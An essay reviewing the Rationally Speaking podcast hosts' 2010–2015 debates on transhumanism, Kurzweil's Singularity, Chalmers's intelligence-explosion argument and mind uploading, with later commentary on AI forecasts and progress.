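# Julia Galef and Massimo Pigliucci on the Singularity, mind uploading and machine intelligence: the Rationally Speaking years, 2010 to 2015

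## The programme and its 2010 debate on transhumanism

Rationally Speaking is a podcast about science, philosophy and the line between good and bad reasoning. It began in January 2010 with Julia Galef and Massimo Pigliucci as hosts. The New York City Skeptics, a local society that promotes scientific scepticism, sponsored it. Pigliucci left in 2015 and Galef carried on alone. In their years together, the two either discussed a subject with each other or questioned a guest. Episodes ran for about half an hour at first and closer to fifty minutes later.

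Pigliucci is a philosopher at the City University of New York who previously worked as an evolutionary biologist. He also ran a blog with the same name as the podcast, and Galef wrote for it. According to O'Reilly's *Julia Galef*, her background was in statistics and social science research. She later advised the AI company OpenAI.

Transhumanism is the view that technology should radically change human bodies and minds, for example to end ageing or raise intelligence. Some transhumanists hope for mind uploading, which means transferring or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer. The Singularity is a supposed future point at which technology, above all machine intelligence, advances so fast that it transforms human life. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects exponential progress in technology generally to produce it around 2045. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*,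 he describes it as the time when computers "change who we are". The mathematician I. J. Good and the philosopher David Chalmers give a separate argument that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines soon leave human intelligence far behind.

No joint episode took the Singularity, in either version, as its subject. The descriptions in Play Podcasts' *Rationally Speaking Podcast* cover all 132 episodes up to Pigliucci's last as co-host, on April 21, 2015, and the word occurs in one of them. That is episode 34 (May 2011), about famous people who spread bad ideas. Rationally Speaking's *Celebrities and the damage they can do* (2011) lists Kurzweil among the puzzling cases, because he had written a book with a homeopath. Neighbouring subjects came up more often:

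| Episode | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | September 2010 | Transhumanism |
| 59 | April 2012 | The argument that we may live in a computer simulation, with the philosopher David Kyle Johnson |
| 95 | October 2013 | Whether the mind is a kind of computer, and uploading, with the philosopher Gerard O'Brien |
| 111 | June 2014 | Human nature |
| 113 | July 2014 | The Turing test, after press reports that a chatbot had passed it |

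### Does transhumanism need a movement?

In episode 17, released on September 12, 2010, the hosts set out to discuss whether transhumanism's goals are realistic and whether they are desirable, according to the notes to Rationally Speaking's *Transhumanism* (2010). Galef called herself sympathetic and began with a mild definition of transhumanists as people who want to use science and technology to make people smarter, healthier, happier and perhaps longer-lived. She argued that this extends what medicine already does. In her view, vaccines and pacemakers improve on the natural body, so anyone who accepts them should have a reason for refusing something stronger.

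Pigliucci first responded that such a broad definition leaves nothing to argue about. In a blog post a few weeks later, Galef (2010) quotes him asking on air whether transhumanism was anything more than using technology to improve the human condition, since that seemed "a pretty uncontroversial point". He also said he saw no necessary objection in principle to radical life extension or to changes in minds and genomes. He did not think it wrong in itself to live to 200, and most of his later criticism was about usefulness, risk and priorities.

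Many transhumanists mean something bolder than Galef's definition. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in the abstract of a talk printed in Penn Arts & Sciences' *Colloquium* (2008), describes people who look forward to radically advanced intelligence, near immortality and deep friendships with artificial creatures. Pigliucci's reply to Galef's post, *Why we don’t need transhumanism* (2010), treats the bold version as the real one. It defines transhumanism as promoting radical alterations to body and mind, by means that include genetic engineering and uploading ("whatever that means"). But Pigliucci still complained that the movement is superfluous, which fits badly with the bold definition. Transhumanists have no opponents under the mild definition, but they plainly do under the bold one, so they have something to argue for.

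Galef's post is mostly a catalogue of those opponents. She had noticed that many educated people call the prospect of much longer and healthier lives terrible, when she would have expected them to call it infeasible or risky. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama, in *Our Posthuman Future*, feared that people would lose an essential humanity, and with it respect for human dignity. The environmental writer Bill McKibben tied meaning to pain and transience. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, saw in genetic engineering a wish for mastery that would erode the sense of life as a gift. William Hurlbut, a physician, called the preoccupation with anti-ageing technology spiritually immature and "unmanly", and the bioethicist Leon Kass wondered whether flowers would be beautiful if they did not wither. Sandel, Hurlbut and Kass had all served on President George W. Bush's bioethics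 council, which Kass chaired. Galef thought somebody had to answer such people, and that doing so was the purpose of transhumanism.

Pigliucci agreed that she had rebutted them, and he shared her bewilderment at secular writers who treat suffering as a good. He still saw no need for a movement, because he thought people would do almost anything to stave off disease and death, so the technology would arrive whether or not anyone campaigned for it.

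The history gives him most of this point, though not all of it. In vitro fertilisation met fierce moral objections in the 1970s and is now routine. On the other hand, Bush announced his council in August 2001 in the same speech in which he restricted federal money for research on embryonic stem cells, so moral views in high places can slow a line of work. (That restriction concerned the status of embryos. It had little to do with enhancement, and other funders carried on.)

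A commenter on Pigliucci's post pointed out that he had called the transhumanist movement irrelevant and then listed open questions about safety, fairness and abuse, which a movement might be a good place to work on. If people really will adopt these technologies with "the consequences be damned", as he put it, that looks like a reason to think about the consequences early. Another commenter added that transhumanists already count precaution among their main subjects.

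### Forecasts, ageing research and strong AI

The hosts agreed more than their tone suggests about whether the transhumanist goals were realistic. Galef granted that futurists who attach dates to their predictions have a poor record. She claimed only that nothing known rules the goals out, with the possible exception of uploading.

Pigliucci used the same poor record as evidence against the whole enterprise. He said that futurists predict badly, and added in writing that they have had no effect on the technology humanity actually developed. On air, he gave the example of strong AI, by which he meant the project of building machines with general, human-like minds, and said it had failed. That verdict now looks wrong, at least about what machines can do. He also said that research on ageing owed nothing to transhumanists, which was largely fair. Cynthia Kenyon's laboratory was doing ordinary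 genetics when it showed in 1993 that a mutation in one gene could double the lifespan of a roundworm. The nearest thing to a counterexample is Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist with a large transhumanist following who raised money for work on the repair of aged tissue.

A bad record with dates shows that the dates are unreliable but leaves open whether the thing will ever happen, so Galef's reasoning was stronger on this point. But her position is easy to hold. Nothing known rules out a great many things that nobody will ever build, and "not impossible" doesn't help a funder choose what to support. A quarrel in the comments on Pigliucci's post shows the difference between these standards. One reader, who meant that physics allows it, insisted that interstellar travel was already possible because a nuclear-powered ship of the Project Orion type could reach a tenth of the speed of light. Pigliucci,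 who meant that nobody can do it, answered that it was not possible and asked where exactly one would go.

Galef recommended a relevant study to listeners, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on expert forecasts. Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades and scored them against events, as he reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The average expert did little better than crude rules, such as assuming that things will go on as they are. Experts who explained everything through one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

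Tetlock's findings count against Kurzweil, whose forecasts rely on a single law of exponential growth. They also give Pigliucci some reason for caution, since Tetlock's experts were overconfident about what could not happen as well as about what would. We can only guess how far findings about elections and wars apply to technology. Galef put a version of that question to Tetlock when she interviewed him in October 2015, after Pigliucci had left the podcast. Play Podcasts lists among their topics how far skill at prediction in one field extends to others.

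### Evolution and human nature

To judge whether enhancement is wise, Galef borrowed a test from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg had set it out in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). Natural selection has worked on the human organism for a very long time, so a change to the body or mind that looks like an easy gain probably has a hidden drawback. Someone who proposes an enhancement therefore has to explain why evolution has not already made it, and Bostrom and Sandberg allow three kinds of explanation.

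One is that conditions have changed. A brain that burned more energy would have been a liability when food was scarce, but in a rich country the extra calories cost almost nothing. Another is that selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, while people also want contentment, health in old age and control over how many children they have. The third is that evolution could not have produced the trait. It builds in small steps from what already exists, and no series of such steps leads to teeth made of diamond. It is also slow, which is why most of the world's adults still digest milk poorly, thousands of years after people began to keep cattle.

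Longer life does fairly well on this test. Selection acts only weakly on what happens to people after they have raised their children, so there is no reason to think it has made old age as good as it could be. But some genes may persist because they help the young even though they harm the old, as the biologist George Williams proposed in 1957. A treatment that removes the late harm of such genes may also remove an early benefit.

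In the episode, Pigliucci objected that nobody knows what altering human nature would do. Bostrom's test does not answer this objection, because a good explanation of why evolution missed an improvement is some evidence that the improvement is real, but does not show what else will change. In his post, Pigliucci compared the genome with the environment and the economy, complex systems that people already manage badly, and asked that they at least be cautious before making irreversible changes. A reader of Galef's post had similarly argued that when breeders selected pigs for meat and chickens for eggs, the traits they ignored got worse. The objection is strongest against heritable changes. A drug that slows ageing or an implant that improves memory raises ordinary questions of medical safety, and its effects on the body are not passed on to the patient's children.

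The hosts also disagreed about whether there is a human nature to protect. Galef accused Fukuyama of two fallacies, believing in a fixed human essence and assuming that what is natural is good. She pointed out that our ancestors were more tribal, less healthy and shorter-lived, and asked whether Fukuyama would have preserved those traits as essentially human. Pigliucci said Fukuyama would not, because improving people's lot through medicine and agriculture is fundamentally different from permanently rewriting their genes. He added that human nature obviously exists, since people differ from chimpanzees.

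Pigliucci was right about the ancestors, because most of the progress Galef listed came from culture and is little evidence of what genetic change would do. His comparison with chimpanzees is weaker, because it shows that humans have distinctive traits but does not answer her second charge, about why those traits should stay as they are. He gave no answer in the post, and may not have wanted one, given what he had said on air about objections in principle.

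They returned to the subject on June 29, 2014. According to Rationally Speaking's *Human nature* (2014), they first asked which traits are built in to being human and how anyone would know, and then whether people should try to protect human nature from change. That seems the right order, because until someone says which traits count, it is unclear what Fukuyama would be defending or Galef would be giving up.

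### Fairness, priorities and overpopulation

Pigliucci warned in the episode that enhancement would create unequal classes of people. In his post, he imagined a privileged few controlling access to long life, and others using the technology for exploitation or war. The rich get nearly any new treatment first, and the usual remedy is to make it cheaper. Intelligence may be a special case, because people who could buy more of it would be better able to acquire everything else, including the next enhancement.

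Readers of Galef's post worried about the opposite outcome. One asked what would be special about Mozart if everyone could play like him. Another replied with a dialogue between two chimpanzees, one of whom fears that general intelligence would make his friend's sister's feat of getting a banana down with a stick less impressive. The joke's serious point is that the benefits of intelligence that come from being ahead of other people would vanish if everybody had more of it, but others, such as understanding what the stars are, would remain.

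Pigliucci also thought that money and scientists should go first to famine and to diseases we already know how to eradicate. This is hard to fault as an argument about public budgets in 2010, but it depends on his forecasts. Age is the largest risk factor for heart disease, cancer and dementia, so a treatment for ageing that worked would rank very high by his own standard of reducing suffering. He ranked it low because he did not expect it to work.

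His last serious objection was overpopulation. People who reproduce and live forever on a finite planet would bring about its collapse in a very short time, he wrote, and he told readers to do the maths. The maths is less one-sided than he supposed. Take a generation of one million people who never die, and let each couple have *n* children. The next generation numbers *n*/2 million and the one after it (*n*/2)² million. Since nobody leaves, the total in millions approaches

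1 + *n*/2 + (*n*/2)² + … = 2/(2 − *n*), if *n* is less than 2.

With one child per couple, the population never passes two million, and with an average of 1.5, it never passes four million. With exactly two, it grows by a million each generation. It grows exponentially only if couples average more than two.

So the outcome depends on how many children ageless people would have. When a reader cited a United Nations estimate that world population would peak around 2050, Pigliucci replied that current trends hardly matter to a discussion of immortality. That was a fair reply, because those trends describe people whose fertile years end. If a couple stayed young for centuries and had a child every fifty years, *n* would rise without limit, and Pigliucci would be right about the collapse, even if not about how fast it would happen.

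### Cryonics and the comparison with religion

Cryonics is the freezing of a body or head soon after legal death, in the hope that future medicine can revive the person. Galef said on air that she had trouble finding scientific rebuttals of it. This is weak evidence for cryonics at best, because scientists rarely write careful refutations of practices they think hopeless, and by 2010 nobody had revived a whole mammal from the temperatures used in cryonics. Still, critics who call cryonics pseudoscience should be able to say whether freezing destroys the brain structures that hold memory and character, and Galef had trouble finding any who tried.

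She herself hesitated because she feared being revived into a bad future. For anyone deciding whether to sign up, this is a more serious worry than a low chance of revival. A low chance only reduces the expected benefit, whereas a bad enough future would make revival a harm, and the person revived might be unable to escape it.

Both hosts rejected the comparison of transhumanism with religion, even though transhumanism promises long life and a transformed world. In her post, Galef instead heard Christian teaching about humility and the virtue of suffering in the language of two of its critics, Kass and Sandel. She asked whom a secular person could be afraid of offending by trying to live longer. Pigliucci classed transhumanism as futurism, which he considered a form of techno-optimism and an outgrowth of an exaggerated faith in science. He thought its followers were naive, rather narcissistic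 and "mostly harmless".

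## Pigliucci's case against the Singularity

Pigliucci thought transhumanists mostly harmless, but he was much more critical of the Singularity, which he attacked in two posts on his blog. In the first, from November 2009, he responded to a talk in which Chalmers argued for an intelligence explosion. In the second, *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Pigliucci (2011) worked through the opening chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and concluded that Kurzweil was a crank. Several of his objections to Kurzweil are good, but from the first comments his readers asked whether they weakened Chalmers's argument.

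### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a coming period of technological change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Pigliucci replied that by this definition there have already been several. This is a fair criticism of the wording, though Kurzweil could answer that the pace would be new. That answer depends on his evidence about pace, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to this law, technological change is a continuation of biological evolution and grows exponentially.

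Pigliucci, a former evolutionary biologist, rejected the biological half of this argument. Natural selection, unlike technology, has no designers, so the two kinds of "evolution" have little in common beyond the name. He also wrote that there is no sensible measure on which biological evolution has been accelerating for billions of years. One reader who defended Kurzweil conceded the point about biology and fell back on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But without the biological claim, Moore's law is only a pattern in the recent history of computing and some related technologies, and the argument no longer gives a reason for that pattern to continue.

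Kurzweil's charts put the Milky Way, the first flowering plants and rock art on a timeline that leads to the transistor. Pigliucci called the milestones arbitrary and noted that some came from Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, which Sagan had meant as a metaphor. A list like this would show acceleration even if nothing had accelerated. People know and care more about recent events, so they give the telephone and the transistor separate entries but cover a hundred million years of early life in a single entry.

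He also doubted that "technological change" can be measured on one scale, since the speed of microprocessors is only one aspect of it. A reader objected that biologists estimate the number of birds in a forest from a sample. But the sample has to be representative, and people plot computing because it has grown so fast, while airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s.

Pigliucci also objected to the sense of purpose in Kurzweil's account. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, from physics and chemistry through DNA and brains to a merger of human and machine intelligence, and finally to a universe that "wakes up". He calls this the universe's destiny. Pigliucci saw in this the old great chain of being, with human-computer hybrids and the Singularity in place of the angels and God, and asked who had set the destiny. One reader took the language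 as metaphor, like Stephen Hawking's remark about knowing the mind of God. That may be so, but Kurzweil's argument also relies partly on the epochs, because they make the next stage look due.

Pigliucci's evidence that Kurzweil forecasts badly was a 2005 prediction he took from the science journalist John Rennie. Kurzweil had said that by 2010 computers would disappear into clothing and the surroundings, and images written directly to the retina would provide full-immersion virtual reality. A reader defended the prediction by pointing to iPods clipped to shirts and military displays that write to the retina, but it is generous to count these as fulfilling it. The reader made a better point in noting that Kurzweil had also foreseen the rise of the internet and the defeat of a chess grandmaster by a computer. One bad forecast picked by an opponent proves little. A proper test would score all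 of Kurzweil's forecasts by rules fixed in advance, as Tetlock did with the experts he studied.

Pigliucci's post cited a book Kurzweil had co-written with a homeopath as another reason to call Kurzweil a crank. A reader replied that Kurzweil's health books had little or nothing to do with homeopathy. Even if they had, bad judgement about medicine would be weak evidence about the growth of computing. Episode 34 of the podcast, released four weeks after the post, also brought up the book. Its description on Play Podcasts presents Prince Charles and the anti-vaccine campaigner Jenny McCarthy as easier targets than Kurzweil or Hawking, who had dismissed philosophy, and raises the question of why so many bright people publicly voice ridiculous notions.

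### A century of progress in an hour

Kurzweil writes that when scientists are a million times more intelligent and work a million times faster, an hour will bring a century of progress. Pigliucci quoted this as a specimen of wild speculation and moved on, but the arithmetic is worth checking. A year has about 8,766 hours, so a million hours of thinking come to

1,000,000 ÷ 8,766 ≈ 114 years.

The century comes entirely from the speed, not from the extra intelligence. The figure is also right only if nothing in science takes time except thinking.

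A commenter on Pigliucci's post saw the problem. Scientists must run experiments and engineers must build prototypes, and a cell culture grows no faster because somebody is thinking quickly. Suppose that experiments take up a share *s* of research time and cannot be hurried, while everything else goes a million times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/1,000,000),

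which is close to 1/*s* unless *s* is minute. If experiments take a tenth of the time, an hour brings about ten hours of progress. If they take a thousandth, it brings about six weeks. More intelligent scientists might need fewer experiments, so these figures are not ceilings, but Kurzweil would have to argue for that.

The commenter thought this ruled out the technological Singularity, since a self-improving machine would also have to build and test its successor. That goes too far, because many software tests run on computers and speed up as the computers do. The delay therefore matters less to an intelligence explosion, at least until the machines need a new chip factory.

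### The "Pigliucci paradox"

Pigliucci ended with what he thought might be a knockdown argument. The story goes that over lunch in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi heard his colleagues say that intelligent life was likely throughout the galaxy, and asked where it was. Even a slow-moving civilisation would have had time to spread that far by now. Pigliucci put the same question to Kurzweil. If Earth is nothing special, and a Singularity that ends with the whole universe waking up is likely, one should have happened elsewhere already. He proposed to call this the "Pigliucci paradox".

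A reader replied that the usual answers to the Fermi paradox also apply to the Singularity. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, or it may destroy itself first. Pigliucci accepted such answers for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence but not for the Singularity, because "if it is that easy, it would have happened already". But Kurzweil's Singularity is supposed to come easily only to a species that already has computers. If hardly any planet produces such a species, that explains both why we have not detected aliens and why we see no sign of a Singularity elsewhere. Kurzweil had argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that humans are probably alone, because a more advanced civilisation would be visible.

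Distance could also hide the evidence, since a galaxy a billion light-years away would still look untouched from Earth if something had transformed it 500 million years ago. And if a wave of intelligence had remade this part of the universe long ago, nobody would be here to observe it.

The paradox is a problem for anyone who believes that technological species are common, that they usually reach Kurzweil's Singularity and that the result spreads at close to the speed of light. Kurzweil can avoid the problem by giving up the first belief. The argument is weak against an intelligence explosion confined to Earth, since superintelligent machines around another star might stay where they are. It is somewhat stronger if such machines would be likely to expand, because then it is strange that none have arrived.

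### Chalmers's argument

One reader agreed with nearly everything in the post but told Pigliucci, "You have successfully argued only against the silliest person in the room". The reader wanted him to address the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which every step seemed sound and only the conclusion was hard to believe. Pigliucci answered that Kurzweil was by far the most visible person in the room and that Chalmers cited Kurzweil abundantly. He also could not see how an intelligence explosion could happen without accelerating change.

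Kurzweil's visibility is a good enough reason to write about him. But the last answer conflates his claim, which depends on technology as a whole speeding up, with the idea of an intelligence explosion, which requires only that AI become good at improving itself.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets the argument out with three definitions. "AI" means artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three steps and a conclusion, each of which holds only "absent defeaters" (roughly, if nothing gets in the way):

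1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. For the first step, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The second step relies on what he calls extendible methods, such as machine learning, where engineers who have built an AI can go on to improve the learning algorithm. The third step is Good's argument about machines that design better machines.

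In a 2009 post, Pigliucci replied to an earlier, spoken version of Chalmers's argument. His first objection was that Chalmers had extrapolated from the growth in computing power. He wrote that extending a trend is a bad way to predict anything unless one understands what causes it, and that nobody understood what causes intelligence. One of his readers pointed out that racing cyclists have been getting faster for a century, and that by the same reasoning they would one day pass the sound barrier.

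The principle is sound, but it mostly doesn't apply to Chalmers's argument. In *The Singularity, Again*, Richard Brown, who was at the same talk, could not remember whether Chalmers had used the word "extrapolation", as Pigliucci insisted he had, but was sure that the argument did not depend on it. The argument rested on evolution and extendible methods. Chalmers calls hardware trends a poor guide, because the main bottleneck is software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Pigliucci's objection has some force against the second step, where Chalmers does rely on a trend, noting that every computing product is soon obsolete and expecting the same of AI.

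Pigliucci had also complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, that he gave no positive reasons for his premises, and that his phrase "absent defeaters" meant only that something will happen unless something stops it. In the paper, Chalmers answers the first two complaints and most of the third. By his definition, a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. If machines turn out to be unable to design better machines, the argument is wrong, because that inability does not count as a defeater.

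Pigliucci's objection about measurement is more fundamental. He doubted that intelligence is one thing that comes in amounts. Brown reports a similar worry from the philosopher Ned Block, who suggested that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that will not explode. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't need the word "intelligence". It needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system create systems with more of that ability, and that brings with it other abilities we care about. This is a good reply, but it replaces a question of definition with a question of fact, which is whether better programmers will also be better at medicine or diplomacy.

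### Can each machine build a better one?

When a reader asked whether AI would keep producing more sophisticated AI, Pigliucci said that it might or might not, and that limits would very likely end the process. Later in the thread he objected to three claims: that what a mind is made of does not matter, that the Singularity will happen very soon, and that it will lead to a runaway process. Chalmers agrees that there are limits, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to them. Pigliucci gave no reason to think that it had.

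A runaway process requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, on which greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But suppose the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then to 2.5%, and so on. The total is

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21,

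so the machines never get more than about 21% past the starting point. Chalmers considers diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. His answer is that small differences in ability can have large effects: Alan Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person invents nothing of the sort. It is a thin answer, since Turing was one of many people whose work led to the computer.

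David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the strongest recent case for doubting the growth that the singularity hypothesis predicts. In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025, he has some sympathy for the complaint that intelligence is hard to define, but doesn't think it refutes the hypothesis. If machines were about to far surpass people on a hundred different tests of reasoning, he says, nobody would be comforted to hear that the tests don't measure intelligence. He objects instead to the speed of the predicted growth, which he takes to be typically hyperbolic, and so faster than exponential. An exponentially growing quantity doubles at equal intervals and never becomes infinite, while in hyperbolic growth the intervals shrink. The interviewer, Jacob Haimes, imagines a system that takes two months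 to produce a better version, which takes one month to produce the next. If the halving never stopped, infinitely many versions would appear within 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 months.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that research tends to have diminishing returns, because good ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This weakens Kurzweil's case, because his smooth curve depended on an ever larger research effort.

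It counts less against the intelligence explosion, because there the machines would do the research. Suppose each doubling of their ability doubles the research they do in a month. If the next doubling needs three times as much research as the last, it takes one and a half times as long, and growth slows down. If it needs one and a half times as much, it takes three quarters as long, and growth speeds up. Bloom's figure covers about twenty doublings, so each needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. On those numbers, growth would keep accelerating. But it is doubtful whether twice as much computing power would yield twice as much useful research, since somebody still has to build and test the chips.

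Thorstad also complains in Into AI Safety that some people now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis, which involves neither accelerating growth nor intelligence far beyond the human level. He wants them to admit that this is a different claim. That is fair, but Chalmers never needed hyperbolic growth. Steady gains of 10% a generation would be enough for his conclusion if the generations were short.

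### The record since 2011

In episode 17 Pigliucci remarked that strong AI was widely considered dead, and in the 2011 comments he wrote of "the abysmal failure of AI". *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, also with the help of AI. Chalmers judges a system only by what it can do, and by that measure the first step of the argument Pigliucci thought absurd has held up much better than his dismissal of it.

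The dates that Chalmers collected, along with his own, make an interesting comparison:

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000 |
| Vernor Vinge, science fiction writer | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | 1996 | An explosion of machine speed and intelligence by 2021 |
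| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 |
| David Chalmers | 2010 | Surprising before 2040, but more likely than not by 2100 |

Good's and Yudkowsky's forecasts were too early. Kurzweil, whose forecasts Pigliucci mocked, now looks closer than the more cautious Chalmers. More recent forecasters have also tended to be too cautious. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Over this short period the optimists came closer than the cautious, which is some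 evidence against Pigliucci's view that futurists consistently get things wrong.

His argument about computing power has also held up poorly. In 2009 he argued that speed could not be what machines lacked, because they were already far faster than people and still nowhere near intelligent. In the following years, researchers made much of their progress by training neural networks with more computing power and data. They extrapolated a trend without understanding why it held, and it continued. Better algorithms mattered too, so Chalmers was partly right about software.

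Rapid progress in AI does not answer the objections to the law of accelerating returns. It does not show that biological evolution is exponential, that flowering plants and transistors belong on one scale, or that the universe has a destiny. Pigliucci's doubt about a runaway process also remains unresolved. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so machines now help to design their successors, as Good expected. But AI could improve quickly for years because companies spend more on it, without each improvement bringing the next one sooner.

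## Whether a mind could run on a computer

An intelligence explosion requires machines that are good at designing machines. Mind uploading requires more, because a person who uploads hopes to go on having experiences. Pigliucci doubted that a computer could have experiences. Galef saw less of a barrier, though she had named uploading as the one transhumanist goal that might be impossible. Uploading came up in episode 17 as a subject that deserved its own show, and three years later it was discussed in part of an episode.

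### Sugar and silicon

In the comments on his 2011 post about Kurzweil, Pigliucci argued that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. A computer can simulate photosynthesis in great detail, but the simulation makes no sugar. He thought a simulated brain might likewise process information as a brain does and still have no mind. He complained that transhumanists had done nowhere near enough work in philosophy and cognitive science to show that uploading was possible, though he did not call it impossible in principle.

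One reader called this dualism, the view that the mind is more than the physical brain. Pigliucci replied that it was no more dualist than saying that photosynthesis needs certain chemicals. He thought the people who believed mental "software" could leave its hardware were closer to dualism. This is a good answer, since a materialist can consistently hold that experience depends on particular physical processes, as digestion does.

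But the comparison with photosynthesis supports Pigliucci's view only if a mind is like sugar, which a simulation can't produce. Some simulations do what they simulate. A simulated calculator really adds, and a program that simulates a chess player plays real chess. Another reader pointed out that functionalists, who think that mental states consist in the roles they play in a system, already deny that a mind is like sugar in this way. Pigliucci called their view a huge and unjustified leap, and noted that the only conscious systems we know are biological. That is true, but it doesn't show that consciousness requires biology, since for most of history the only systems that could play chess were biological too.

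He was also suspicious of substrate independence, the claim that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Silicon forms a much narrower range of complex molecules than carbon does, so it is far from obvious that life could be based on it. He thought the same might be true of minds. This is a weak argument about computers, because chips do not rely on silicon's ability to build large molecules. It is a stronger argument against replacing neurons one at a time, since an artificial neuron in a living brain would have to exchange chemical signals with its neighbours.

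In 2010 Pigliucci debated the Singularity with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bloggingheads, a website for video discussions, and suggested that a mind might need carbon. A listener later complained that the two had barely reached the Singularity because Pigliucci spent most of the time attacking functionalism and treated intelligence and consciousness as the same thing. Another listener thought Yudkowsky had missed the point. The first then conceded that Yudkowsky had explained himself badly, and suggested that Pigliucci grant functionalism for the sake of argument and criticise the Singularity on that basis. That would have made a better debate, because a machine could outthink people whether or not it felt anything.

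Pigliucci (2014) set out his case at greater length in *Mind uploading*, a chapter of the collection *Intelligence Unbound*. He was answering *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014), an extract from Chalmers's paper on the Singularity in the same book. Chalmers argued that a system with the same functional organisation as a brain would be conscious, whatever its material. Pigliucci replied that only experiment could show whether silicon neurons would work as well as carbon ones. He also argued that not just any chemical would do, because neurons have to grow, form connections and respond to chemical signals.

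John Danaher, who reviewed the exchange for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, thought Pigliucci had a strong case on this point. If engineers copied everything in a brain, they would have made another biological brain, and if they left something out, it might be the thing that mattered. In Danaher's summary, a conscious upload is possible only if we know how to build a functional copy of a brain, and we don't, so a conscious upload is not possible. This version of the argument is too strong, because aeroplanes were possible in 1800 even though nobody knew how to build one. Our ignorance means that nobody should be confident either that uploading is possible or that it isn't, which is all Pigliucci claims in his more careful statements.

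### Digital and analog computation

Pigliucci also criticised the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. Some of its defenders support it with the Church-Turing thesis, which is that a Turing machine, an idealised digital computer, can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules step by step. Pigliucci (2013) objected that the thesis doesn't show how brains work, since they might not work by following rules.

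He was right about the thesis, which philosophers of mind often misunderstand, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*. The blog post *computation unlimited* (2013) suggested that he might be quibbling. His objection refutes a bad proof of the computational theory but gives no reason to think the theory is false. To give one, he would need to identify a process in the brain that a computer cannot imitate, and nobody has found one.

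In his 2014 chapter, Pigliucci drew on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, an early champion of the computational theory of mind. Fodor came to think that the theory explained specialised processes, such as parsing a sentence, but not "global" ones, such as working out which of the things one knows bear on a problem. Danaher called this little more than an appeal to authority, since Pigliucci gave none of Fodor's reasons and left out the psychologist Steven Pinker's reply. As a claim about machines, it is also less plausible now, because language models run on digital computers and bring knowledge from many fields to a single question, although they may not do it the way people do.

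Episode 95, Rationally Speaking Podcast's *The computational theory of mind* (2013), brought in a guest who accepted that the mind computes but doubted that it does so digitally. Gerard O'Brien, a philosopher at the University of Adelaide, began by distinguishing two kinds of computation. A digital computer manipulates separate symbols, such as zeros and ones, according to rules. An analog computer uses a physical quantity that varies as the thing it represents varies. A slide rule, for example, marks each number at a distance proportional to its logarithm. Someone who lays the length for 2 end to end with the length for 3 arrives at 6, because

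log 2 + log 3 = log 6.

The slide rule gives the right answer because lengths add in the same way as logarithms, not because it follows a program. If brains compute like this, their computation depends partly on their physical properties, and a digital computer that calculates what a brain will do next describes the process without carrying it out. This is a better version of Pigliucci's point about photosynthesis because it gives a reason the material might matter.

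This argument is stronger about consciousness than about intelligence. A digital computer can approximate an analog one as closely as anybody wants, and neurons are noisy. If a neuron's signal is reliable only to about one part in a thousand, ten binary digits are enough to record it, because they distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 levels and further precision would record only noise. A good enough digital imitation should therefore behave like the brain, even if O'Brien is right about how the brain works.

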